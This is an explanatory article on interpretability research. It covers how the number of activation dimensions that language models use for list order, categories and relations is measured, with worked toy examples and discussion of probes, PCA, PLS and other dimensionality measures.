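# How many dimensions language models use to represent indices, categories and relations

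## Activations, subspaces and structured variables

For each word or piece of a word, a large language model computes a vector with hundreds or thousands of coordinates at every stage of processing. These vectors contain whatever the model has worked out about the text so far. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, tries to find out where in the vectors this information is and what form it takes. Some information takes up surprisingly few dimensions. For example, an item's position in a list often shows up along one or a few directions out of thousands, and it is not obvious how to interpret such a small number.

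*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces interest in such vectors to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton and others described how a network can represent a concept across many units instead of in a single dedicated one. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman looked for the main directions of variation in a small network's internal states and tracked those states as the network processed a sentence word by word. Between 2016 and 2019 researchers trained simple classifiers on successive layers to test whether they could recover properties such as syntactic category or sentence length.

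### From text to activations

A model first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. A typical vocabulary holds 30,000 to 130,000 tokens (Guha, 2026, *Representational Capacity*), and each model splits text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*).

Each token starts as a vector from a fixed table, and a stack of *layers* then revises that vector. In each layer, attention brings in information only from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector rather than replacing it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token.

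An *activation* is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer. Guha gives activation lengths of 768 to 8,192 coordinates. Gaperon, the Llama-style model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per activation, so a twenty-token sentence produces 640 activations, or about 2.6 million numbers.

It would be convenient if each of the 4,096 coordinates stood for something. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, calls this the local view and contrasts it with the distributed one, on which every coordinate takes part in encoding many things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give a reason not to expect much from single coordinates, at least in word vectors. Multiply every vector by some invertible matrix, let the next set of weights undo the multiplication,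 and the result is a model with identical outputs and entirely different coordinates. Nothing in the arithmetic favours coordinate 17 over a mixture of coordinates 17, 408 and 3,000. (Where a layer applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, the coordinates do have a special status, though even there many respond to unrelated things.)

### Boxes and their contents

Much of the work on these questions uses very simple texts. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, use one that lists the contents of seven boxes, beginning "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M". The prompt ends with "Box Z contains the", and the correct next word is "coffee".

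The boxes are the *entities* in this text. Coffee, stone and map are *attributes*, and *is in* is the *relation* that connects each attribute to its entity. To answer, the model needs some internal record of which attribute goes with which entity. Researchers call this record *binding*. The text also has an *order of mention*, which gives each pair an index: coffee and Box Z have index 0, stone and Box M have index 1, and map and Box H have index 2. The index can't be inferred from a box's letter, since another text may mention Box Z last. It also differs from a token's position. Adding "I will find out that" to the front of the text moves every token to the right, but Box Z is still the first box.

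Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at "M" can depend on the coffee and Box Z but not on anything later. This is enough information to determine that M is the second box. When "Box Z" appears again in the closing question, its activation can depend on the whole list.

The index is a simple *structured variable*, a quantity whose values have a known arrangement, in this case an order. Days of the week form a cycle. When a text contains several relations, the arrangement becomes a grid. In an example from Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Each city has one index for the person and one for the relation, so Berlin belongs to the second person and the second relation. Other variables are unordered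 sets of categories, such as animal, plant and tool. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, observe that "about an animal" has no natural opposite in the way that "male" has "female", so there is no obvious pair of cases to compare.

When a variable's values have a known arrangement, researchers can check the geometry of the activations against it. An ordered sequence fits on a line, but a cycle fits only if it is cut somewhere, which puts two neighbours at opposite ends, such as Sunday and Monday in a week. A grid suggests two directions, one for each index. For an unordered set, it is much less clear what to expect, except that different categories should have different positions.

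### Directions, projections and subspaces

A *direction* in activation space is a vector of length 1, so directions differ only in which way they point. The *projection* of an activation onto a direction is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates, and it measures how far the activation extends in that direction. The table shows an example with three coordinates and invented numbers, using the perpendicular directions *u* = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and *w* = (2/3, −2/3, −1/3).

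| Box | Order of mention | Activation | Reading along *u* | Reading along *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0 | (2, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| M | 1 | (0, 4, 1) | 2 | −3 |
| H | 2 | (4, 1, 0) | 3 | 2 |

For Box Z, the reading along *u* is 2·2/3 + 1·1/3 − 1·2/3 = 1. Each reading combines all three coordinates, and the readings rise with the order of mention, running 1, 2, 3 down the table. No single coordinate of the activations rises this way, since the first runs 2, 0, 4, the second 1, 4, 1 and the third −1, 1, 0.

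A *subspace* is the set of all combinations of a few fixed directions. The sums of a multiple of *u* and a multiple of *w* form a plane, a two-dimensional subspace, and the two readings in the table locate each box in it. Box Z projects to 1·*u* + 1·*w* = (4/3, −1/3, 1/3). Subtracting that point from Box Z's activation leaves (2/3, 4/3, −4/3). The same vector is left over for Box M and Box H, so the three boxes differ only within the plane, and the readings along *u* are enough to order them. The calculation is the same with 4,096 coordinates, but the sums are longer.

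### Finding directions and testing them

In a real model, researchers have to find *u* themselves. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions are called *components*. PCA does not use labels, so whether an index appears among the first components depends on what else varies in the texts a researcher has chosen. The three boxes in the table, for example, vary far more along *w* than along *u*, so the first component is within five degrees of *w*. It accounts for 88 per cent of the variance and puts the boxes in the order M, Z, H. Only the second component puts them in the order of mention.

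A *linear probe* does use labels. The researcher collects activations for which the answer is known, and fits weights *W* and an offset *b* so that *W*·*x* + *b* is close to the answer for each activation *x*. For the boxes in the table, the weights *u* with an offset of −1 give 0, 1, 2 exactly. The weights (1, 1, 0) with an offset of −3 do too, so a probe can work without identifying a unique direction. Even a perfect probe shows only that the information can be read from the activations. High accuracy does not establish that the model uses that information, a caution that the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) treats as standard.

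To test whether a model uses the information in an activation, researchers use an *intervention*, which means changing the activation while the model runs and checking whether the answer changes. One kind of intervention is activation patching. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model first runs on "The Eiffel Tower is in", and its activations are saved. It then runs on "The Colosseum is in", where the answer is Rome. Finally, it runs on the second prompt again, with the activation at one layer and one token replaced by its counterpart from the first run. If the answer changes to Paris, that activation carried enough of the difference between the two prompts to produce the new answer.

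Another kind adds a *steering vector* to the activation. Adding *u* to Box Z's activation in the table gives (8/3, 4/3, −1/3). This changes the reading along *u* to 2, which is Box M's value, and leaves the reading along *w* at 1. If a model with these activations used *u* to look up contents, it should now complete "Box Z contains the" with "stone".

### The linear representation hypothesis

All these methods assume that adding vectors and projecting them onto directions are the right operations for studying what a model represents. The general claim behind them is the *linear representation hypothesis*, that concepts correspond to directions, or to subspaces of a few dimensions, in activation space. The intuition comes from word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". In Elhage and colleagues' version, each feature of the input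 has its own direction *W*ᵢ, and the activation is a weighted sum *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …, where *x*ᵢ measures how strongly feature *i* is present. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credit that formulation with popularizing the term. They counted two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three meanings of the hypothesis. The first is that the differences between matched pairs such as king and queen all lie along one line. The second is that a linear probe can measure the concept. The third is that adding a fixed vector changes the concept in the model's output and leaves other concepts alone. Park and colleagues prove that the three can be unified by choosing a suitable way of measuring angles, but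 the proof concerns concepts with two opposing values, and Lee and colleagues stress that it covers only the last layer.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that a difference between two activations and the weights of a probe are different kinds of object, although both are lists of 4,096 numbers. They respond differently to a change of units. If we double the first coordinate of every activation, the first entry of every difference also doubles, but the first weight of the probe must be halved to keep its readings the same.

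The formula of Elhage and colleagues gives each feature a single direction. Chris Olah, one of its authors, later wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this had conflated two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly, so that they add up and grow in proportion to their intensity. Olah thinks the second is the one that matters. Yao and colleagues likewise let a feature be a line or a subspace of *k* dimensions, and they consider the hypothesis equally linear in both cases. A cycle that needs a plane is consistent with this broader version, but it contradicts the claim that every concept has a single direction. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) adds a stricter requirement, that the subspace contain all the information about the concept.

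Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of this sort can be tested only if it specifies the model, the layer, the feature, the texts, and whether the model uses the information or the information is merely present. This also applies to a count of dimensions. For example, "order of mention takes two dimensions" is shorthand for a claim about one layer of one model on one family of texts.

If a researcher can tell seven boxes apart along one or two components, that alone shows very little about the model. Seven distinct points in a space of 4,096 dimensions fall at seven distinct places when projected onto almost any line, and a probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labels for seven activations. The evidence is stronger if the same component also sorts boxes with new letters and new contents, and stronger still if moving an activation along that component changes which object the model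 names. Even then, there are at least two possible explanations for the small number of components. The model may have a general scale for order, on which "third" is one value among others and has no direction of its own. Or the number may be small because the texts contain only seven boxes and one relation, and hardly anything else in them varies.

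## What "number of dimensions" can mean

The three boxes in the table above differ in only two dimensions because any three points lie in a plane. Other activations would also have given two dimensions, or one if the points fell on a line, so we can't learn anything about the model from the number two. To learn something from a small count, we need to know what the researchers counted and how large the count could have been.

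Researchers use "dimension" for at least six quantities: the number of directions in which the class means differ, the number of components that hold a fixed share of the variance, a weighted count of components, the number of components a predictor needs, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on a curve or surface, and the number of directions one has to edit to change the model's answer. All six equal 1 for evenly spaced points on a straight line, but they differ for most other shapes, sometimes by a lot.

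### The span of the class means

Suppose a variable has *K* values. For example, order of mention has seven values in texts with seven boxes. The *class mean* of a value is the average activation over all inputs with that value, so the mean for "third box" averages over many letters and contents. The *span dimension* is the number of independent directions among the differences between the class means *m*₁, …, *m*_K.

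The differences between *K* means span at most *K* − 1 dimensions. The *K* − 1 differences *m*₂ − *m*₁, …, *m*_K − *m*₁ are enough to build all the others. For example, *m*₃ − *m*₂ = (*m*₃ − *m*₁) − (*m*₂ − *m*₁). With seven boxes, the differences therefore span at most six dimensions, whether the model has 768 coordinates per activation or 8,192. Measuring the means from the origin can add one dimension, but it only reflects an offset that all seven means share, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

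*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing a concept from activations, gives the span a precise meaning. The average output of a linear predictor over a class equals its output at the class mean. If all the means coincide, the predictor has the same average output for every class, and the paper proves that it then cannot beat a constant guess. The reverse also holds: if no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, the means coincide. An edit that deletes all linear information about a variable therefore has to remove exactly the directions in which the class means differ. For 18 parts of speech in BERT, an older language model, this came to 17 dimensions. (Information that only a nonlinear predictor can read may survive.)

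In practice the span is a crude measure because its dimension is nearly always *K* − 1. Researchers compute class means from a finite number of noisy activations, and even a tiny difference in a new direction adds a whole dimension. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) applied the same method to vectors representing whole documents, and the number of directions in the fitted edit equalled the maximum for both categorical variables it tried.

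### Weighting directions by variance

Most published counts therefore give weak directions less weight. They start from PCA, either on the class means or on all the activations, which gives a variance for each component (λ₁ for the largest, then λ₂ and so on). The simplest count is the number of components needed to reach a chosen share of the total variance. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues, 2026) lists 80, 90, 95 and 99 per cent as typical choices. Nothing in the data favours one of these over another, and the choice can change the count.

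The *participation ratio* avoids a cut-off:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If *n* components have equal variance and the rest have none, this gives *n*. If one of the *n* variances then shrinks, the ratio falls to somewhere between *n* − 1 and *n*, which is why *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a "softer" version of the rank. *Effective rank* uses entropy instead. Divide each variance by the total to get shares *p*₁, *p*₂, …, and compute

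exp(−*p*₁ ln *p*₁ − *p*₂ ln *p*₂ − …)

The effective rank also equals *n* when *n* components have equal variance. Otherwise it is higher than the participation ratio, as *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows. For the three boxes, whose two components hold 88 and 12 per cent of the variance, the participation ratio is 1.27 and the effective rank is 1.44.

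The gap widens when there are many weak directions, because effective rank is more sensitive to them. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses both measures on text embeddings after subtracting the overall mean. Without that step, the offset common to all the vectors dominates the result. The paper computes separate values for variation within groups, between groups and in the pooled data. For a structured variable, the variation between class means is usually the relevant one, since the pooled activations also vary with letters, contents and anything else in the text.

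### Curves and intrinsic dimension

All the counts so far are linear, meaning they measure how large a flat space the points need. *Intrinsic dimension* is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on a curve or surface, however it bends. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, explain the difference with a ring. One angle locates any point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 1, but a flat ring needs two linear dimensions and a warped one needs three or more. In recordings they cite, the activity of cells that track which way a mouse is facing formed a twisted ring with a linear dimension much larger than one.

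The table gives the counts for five toy cases.

| Points | Ceiling *K* − 1 | Span | Components for 90% / 95% of variance | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four evenly spaced on a line | 3 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five on a shallow bend | 4 | 2 | 1 / 2 | 1.17 | 1.32 | 1 |
| Seven evenly spaced on a flat circle | 6 | 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
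| Seven on a twisted ring | 6 | 6 | 6 / 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Four corners of a regular tetrahedron | 3 | 3 | 3 / 3 | 3 | 3 | none implied |

Variance-based counts depend on the units of the coordinates. The bend consists of the points (*t*, *t*²/4) for *t* = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2. Its first component runs along *t*, accounts for 92 per cent of the variance and puts the points in order. Multiplying each point's second coordinate by four loses no information and leaves the span and the intrinsic dimension unchanged, but it raises the participation ratio from 1.17 to 1.95. The first component then runs along the second coordinate, which is the same for *t* = −2 and *t* = 2, so it no longer puts the points in order.

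The twisted ring is a more extreme case. A point at angle θ has the six coordinates cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ and sin 3θ. Seven evenly spaced points on this ring are all the same distance from one another and span all six dimensions, so nobody could tell them from seven unrelated categories using only the class means. *Engineering recurrent neural networks from task-relevant manifolds and dynamics* also describes a ring that winds through every dimension of a network's activity.

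One can draw a smooth curve through any finite set of points, including the corners of the tetrahedron, so the points alone don't determine a curve. Intrinsic dimension therefore makes sense only when there are values in between, or at least enough activations to fill in the shape.

Researchers often estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. In *d* dimensions, the number of points within a radius *r* grows in proportion to *r*^*d*, so the probability that a point's second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as its nearest is 1/2^*d*. That is a half on a curve, a quarter on a surface, and less than one in a thousand in ten dimensions. The TwoNN method finds the *d* that best fits the observed ratios of these two distances. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, applied it and two related methods to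 28 language models answering multiple-choice questions. In the output of the feed-forward networks, the estimates typically rose over the early layers, peaked and then fell, so intrinsic dimension varies between layers even within one model.

Linear and intrinsic counts can differ by a factor of a hundred in language models. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, generated 17-word sentences by filling 12 slots with words from lists of 50, and recorded the activation at the last token. The intrinsic dimension was around 10 in models of very different sizes. The number of linear components needed to explain 99 per cent of the variance was on the order of 1,000 and grew in proportion to the length of the activation vector. The estimate of 10 may be too low, because Fadanni and colleagues find that neighbour-based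 methods need a sample that grows exponentially with the dimension and tend to underestimate dimensions above about 10. But this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### One vector can read any numbering

Another way is to count the components a predictor needs to reach a given accuracy. This seems more relevant because it ignores variation unrelated to the variable, but it doesn't work when the label is a single number.

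A linear probe for one number has one vector of weights. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*: the covariance between an activation and a single numeric label is one vector, so its rank is at most one, however many dimensions the values occupy. For example, suppose a model represents four values as the corners of a tetrahedron, at (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). A probe with weights (0, 1, 2, 3) outputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 for them without error, although the corners have no order and span three dimensions. A researcher who found this vector might well report that the model has a direction for order of mention.

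The problem becomes clear when we scramble the labels. The weights (2, 0, 3, 1) give the same corners the labels 2, 0, 3, 1 without error, and any other numbering works too. For four evenly spaced points on a line, however, the best linear prediction of 2, 0, 3, 1 has an R² of exactly zero, and a linear probe fails on most other orders as well. A circle lies between these cases. If we number seven points on a flat circle from 0 to 6, the best linear probe reaches an R² of 0.66, because its output can't rise steadily all the way round the circle and then drop straight from 6 to 0.

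A better target for counting is a set of *K* yes-or-no labels, one for each value. Predicting all of them together takes as many directions as the class means span: three for the tetrahedron, two for the flat circle and one for the line. (With PLS, even a single numeric label can take several components, because of the way the method searches for its one vector.)

These directions can also differ greatly in importance. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial on predicting one brain area's activity from another's, gives the example of a predictor with ten dimensions in which the first two account for 95 per cent of the predicted variance. If the two strong dimensions are equal and so are the eight weak ones, the predictor can correctly be described as having 10 dimensions by rank, 2.2 by participation ratio or 2.6 by effective rank.

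### How many directions an edit needs

The last of the six quantities is the number of independent directions needed to edit the activation so that any value can be changed into any other. Editing a single pair doesn't reveal the dimension, because it takes only one vector, the difference between the two class means, whether the values lie on a line or at the corners of a tetrahedron. The edits have to work for every pair. On a line, they are all multiples of the same vector. On a flat circle, their direction depends on the starting point, but they all lie in one plane. The edits between the tetrahedron's six pairs of corners take three independent directions. A model may rely on only some of the directions in which the means differ, so the edits may need fewer directions than the means span.

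Some researchers instead count how many directions they must delete to remove the information. They fit a probe, delete the directions it uses from the activations, and repeat with a new probe until none succeeds. This count can be far larger than the dimension of the span. In the part-of-speech experiment in *LEACE*, 20 rounds of this procedure removed 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for the direct method, and some of the information still remained.

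Jin and colleagues show why this number is unreliable. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, *S* and *N*, where the sign of *S* determines the label and *N* is independent noise. The best probe uses the first coordinate. Deleting that direction leaves only noise, so the count is 1. If we mix the coordinates so that the activation is (*S* + *N*, *N*), the best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first to recover *S*, so its direction is (1, −1). Deleting this direction leaves *S* + 2*N*, which still carries some information about the label, so a second deletion is necessary. Yet deleting only the first coordinate, the only one in which the class means differ, would have been enough. In a larger example, with eight coordinates and a two-dimensional label, the procedure stopped after two deletions in the original coordinates and after eight in all 200 stretched versions.

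Measuring intrinsic dimension also cannot replace an editing experiment. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) compared several geometric measures with how strongly steering vectors shifted the answers of six models. The intrinsic dimension of the differences between paired activations had correlations of only 0.16 to 0.39 with the size of the shift. The ratio of the distance between the class means to the scatter around them had correlations of 0.69 to 0.82.

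### Two indices at once

When a variable has two indices, the number of dimensions depends much more on how the class means are arranged. Suppose a text has three people and four relations, which gives twelve combinations, each with its own class mean. Let *i* index the *I* people and *j* index the *J* relations.

The most economical of the usual proposals gives each index a line, so that the mean for a combination is *c* + *i*·*a* + *j*·*b*, with a fixed offset *c* and two fixed directions *a* and *b*. This takes two dimensions, however many people and relations there are. (It would take only one if *a* and *b* were parallel. With *a* = 4*b*, for example, the twelve combinations would sit at twelve evenly spaced positions on a single line.)

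An *additive code* is less strict. Each person has a vector *u*_i, each relation has a vector *v*_j, and the mean is *c* + *u*_i + *v*_j. The vectors for people can have any arrangement, and so can the vectors for relations. By the same argument as for a single variable, differences between people contribute at most *I* − 1 directions and differences between relations at most *J* − 1, so the total is at most (*I* − 1) + (*J* − 1). *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) proves this bound for any number of indices, with one extra dimension because it also counts the common offset *c*. It also gives a test for additivity. A code is additive if and only if the difference between two combinations does not depend on what the combinations share. For example, going from the first relation to the second must add the same vector for Sean as for Jose.

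An *unrestricted code* can put each combination anywhere, so its only limit is the general ceiling of *IJ* − 1 dimensions. The extra (*I* − 1)(*J* − 1) dimensions can represent what is specific to each combination. Trager and colleagues give the example of "green house", whose meaning is not the sum of the meanings of "green" and "house".

| Values of each index | A line for each | Additive, at most | Unrestricted, at most |
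|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 by 4 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| 7 by 7 | 2 | 12 | 48 |

In the 2-by-2 row, with two people and two relations, every additive code is also a pair of lines, because two points always lie on a line. An experiment must include at least three values of an index to tell these possibilities apart.

The differences grow quickly with more indices. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on sequences that five hidden processes generated together. To predict the next token, a model has to keep track of its beliefs about each process, which vary in two dimensions. Representing these beliefs separately takes 10 dimensions, while a joint code for all the combinations takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. During training, the number of components needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance fell to about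 10. The main experiments used activations with only 120 coordinates, which could not have held the full joint code, but models with 480 coordinates gave similar results. A variance threshold can also understate the number of dimensions a code uses. The joint code would have reached 95 per cent with 135 components, little more than half of its 242 dimensions.

### Low compared with what

A dimension count can be low compared with the number of coordinates in an activation or with *K* − 1, the maximum for *K* means. For seven boxes in a model with 4,096 coordinates, the maximum is six, a tiny fraction of the available dimensions. Finding six would not be evidence of any particular arrangement, because seven means placed at random in 4,096 dimensions would be almost equally far apart, with a participation ratio close to six. Finding two would show something about how the model arranges the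 boxes, and "two out of a possible six" is a more informative way to report this than "two out of 4,096".

Neuroscientists have had a similar problem. Recordings from many neurons often vary in only a few dimensions, which some researchers took as a sign of special organisation in the brain. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, argues that low dimensionality is probably to be expected because laboratory tasks are so constrained. In *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026) tested the idea with a randomly connected simulated network. Its activity was as low-dimensional as recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys reaching in eight directions, except over the shortest time windows. The recordings were so short that the possible predictions differed by at most about three dimensions, which was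 too little to distinguish random wiring from organised wiring.

Zhao and colleagues suggest measuring how the dimension of the average activity grows as an experiment adds conditions. For a language model, the equivalent would be adding boxes. If the class means lie on a line or a flat circle, they still span only one or two dimensions when the number of boxes increases from 7 to 14. If every box has an independent direction, the span rises from 6 dimensions to 13.

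Even a count far below the ceiling does not prove that the values are in order. Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, ask how many dimensions a model needs to represent the same concepts in many languages. They construct a code that attaches a language vector to each concept vector, and prove that the number of extra dimensions need only grow logarithmically with the number of languages. About 30 are enough for 7,000 languages, far below the ceiling of 6,999. The language vectors only have to be a suitable distance apart, and need not form a line, a circle or any other meaningful pattern. A low count rules out a separate, independent direction for every value, but researchers have to look at the positions themselves to find out whether the third box lies between the second and the fourth.

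## Estimating how many components are needed

Researchers don't know in advance how many dimensions the class means span in a real model, so they fit predictors with one component, then two, then three, and note where accuracy stops improving. For ordered and numeric variables, they often use *partial least squares regression* (PLS), which *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) applies to facts such as people's years of birth. The counts are small, often between two and six. They depend partly on the variable, but also on what else varies in the activations, how the researcher codes the labels and the stopping rule.

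### From activations to a curve

The first step is to collect activations for examples with known values. Heinzerling and Inui asked Llama 2 13B, a model with 5,120 coordinates per activation, questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They used 1,000 well-known people for birth year and 1,000 entities for each of five other properties: year of death, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. They labeled each example with the number the model gave, right or wrong, because they wanted to know what in the activation correlates with the model's answer.

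The next step is to choose a layer and a token. Even a short question produces hundreds of activations, so the best result among them will be partly luck. The choice should therefore use examples kept out of the final measurement. Heinzerling and Inui ran a coarse search on a smaller model with one property, years of birth. They chose the last token of the entity's name, about 30 per cent of the way through the layers, and used that setting for every property and model. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, chose the layer and the number of components on 1,000 examples per property, then took their measurements on 402 other people and 777 other places.

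With the layer and token fixed, the researcher fits a predictor with *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and plots R² against *k* for examples left out of the fitting. R² is the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

Here *y* is the true label, *ŷ* the prediction and *ȳ* the average label. A perfect predictor scores 1. A predictor scores below 0 on new examples if it does worse than always guessing the average.

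It is essential to test the fit on examples left out of it, because with 1,000 examples and 5,120 coordinates, an unrestricted linear regression can usually fit any labels. Restricting the regression to a few components reduces this overfitting, but each component still has one adjustable weight per coordinate. When Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*, replaced the vectors of 13,365 English words with random 300-coordinate vectors, a three-component fit still accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in the words' ratings, or roughly 300 divided by 13,365. The problem gets much worse as the number of coordinates approaches the number of examples.

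Examples from the same text should all go on the same side of the train-test split. Dai and colleagues' stories about people and their cities each contain twelve attribute tokens, and a predictor trained on eleven of them may predict the twelfth using features specific to that story.

As a control, the researcher repeats the whole fit with the labels shuffled across examples, so that Karl Popper might get someone else's year of birth. In Heinzerling and Inui's experiments, neither shuffled labels nor random vectors gave a usable predictor. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki turn the shuffle into an exact test. They compare the real score with the scores from *B* shuffles, refitting each time, and compute

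*p* = (1 + the number of shuffles that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible *p* is 0.001. The test assumes that the examples are independent, which is another reason to be cautious about results from twelve tokens in one story.

### How PLS chooses its components

One could run PCA on the activations and predict the label from the first *k* components, but PCA ignores the label when it chooses them. PLS uses the label from the start. Let *X* be the table of activations, with one row per example, and *y* the column of labels, both with their averages subtracted. The first PLS direction *w* is the vector of length 1 with the greatest covariance between *Xw*, the readings along *w*, and the label:

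*w*₁ = the unit vector that maximises Cov(*Xw*, *y*), which is proportional to *X*ᵀ*y*

Each coordinate gets a weight proportional to its covariance with the label, so this step takes a single multiplication. Covariance is correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, so PLS favours directions that both predict the label and vary a lot. It tends to leave directions that predict the label well but vary little for later components.

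To find the next component, PLS removes what the current one already explains. This is called *deflation*. Let *t*₁ = *Xw*₁ be the readings. PLS regresses every coordinate on *t*₁, which gives a vector of slopes *p*₁, and regresses the label on *t*₁, which gives a slope *q*₁. It then subtracts both predictions:

*X* becomes *X* − *t*₁*p*₁ᵀ, and *y* becomes *y* − *q*₁*t*₁

The second direction comes from the same rule applied to what is left, and so on. After *k* rounds, the prediction is *q*₁*t*₁ + … + *q*ₖ*t*ₖ. (With several labels, *w*₁ instead maximises the sum of the squared covariances with each of them.)

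The two methods can give very different counts. Heinzerling and Inui's models of numeric properties have 2 to 17 PLS components, which they compare with the 50 to 100 PCA components in earlier work on places and dates. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) uses language-model activations to predict brain recordings from people listening to speech. A predictor that used the recordings to choose its directions needed 20 dimensions on average in one dataset, while PCA generally needed hundreds for comparable accuracy.

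### What the curves showed for years of birth

Five of the six properties reached an R² of at least 0.79 in Llama 2 13B. The table gives the number of PLS components at which each curve peaked, and the number needed to reach 95, 90 and 80 per cent of the peak.

| Property | Highest R² | Components at the peak | 95% of peak | 90% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 0.91 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
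| Year of death | 0.84 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Latitude | 0.82 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 17 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Population | 0.79 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In all four models that Heinzerling and Inui tested, reaching 95 per cent of the peak took two to six components, and reaching 80 per cent took two or three. They also found that moving activations along individual components directly affected the models' answers. Without any edit, Llama 2 13B correctly gives Karl Popper's year of birth as 1902. The next table shows its answers after the largest edit in each direction. The last column is the rank correlation between edit size and year, which equals 1 if a larger edit always gives a later year.

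| Component | Largest positive edit | Largest negative edit | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1941 | 1815 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1955 | 1902 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1980 | 1902 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 1980 | 1858 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 2012 | 1880 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 1929 | 1906 | 0.39 |

The component with the greatest covariance, number 1, did not produce the most regular changes. Component 5 did.

The edits don't establish that the model represents a year of birth in at least five dimensions. Suppose the model reads the year along a single direction *r*. Moving the activation by *α* along component *w*ₖ changes that reading by *α* times the projection of *w*ₖ onto *r*. Every component not at right angles to *r* will therefore shift the answer, and the one closest to *r* may well be the fifth.

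The counts also depend heavily on the stopping rule. For longitude, different rules give 17, 6, 5 or 3 components. A rule based on a percentage of the peak also ignores how high the peak is. In Falcon 7B, two components reach 95 per cent of the peak for elevation, but that peak is only 0.23.

Another common choice is the *one-standard-error rule*, which takes the smallest *k* whose R² is within one standard error of the best. Some researchers fix *k* in advance. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) used five components throughout and obtained an R² above 0.8 for years of birth, years of death and latitudes in Llama 3 8B. Five components are therefore enough for that accuracy, but fewer might be too. Any of these rules is defensible if the researcher chooses it before seeing the curve and reports R² together with the number of components.

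### Why one number can take several components

A year is a single number, so one dimension is enough to represent it. Heinzerling and Inui acknowledge that their subspaces have more dimensions than years or coordinates should need. The extra dimensions may come partly from how PLS works.

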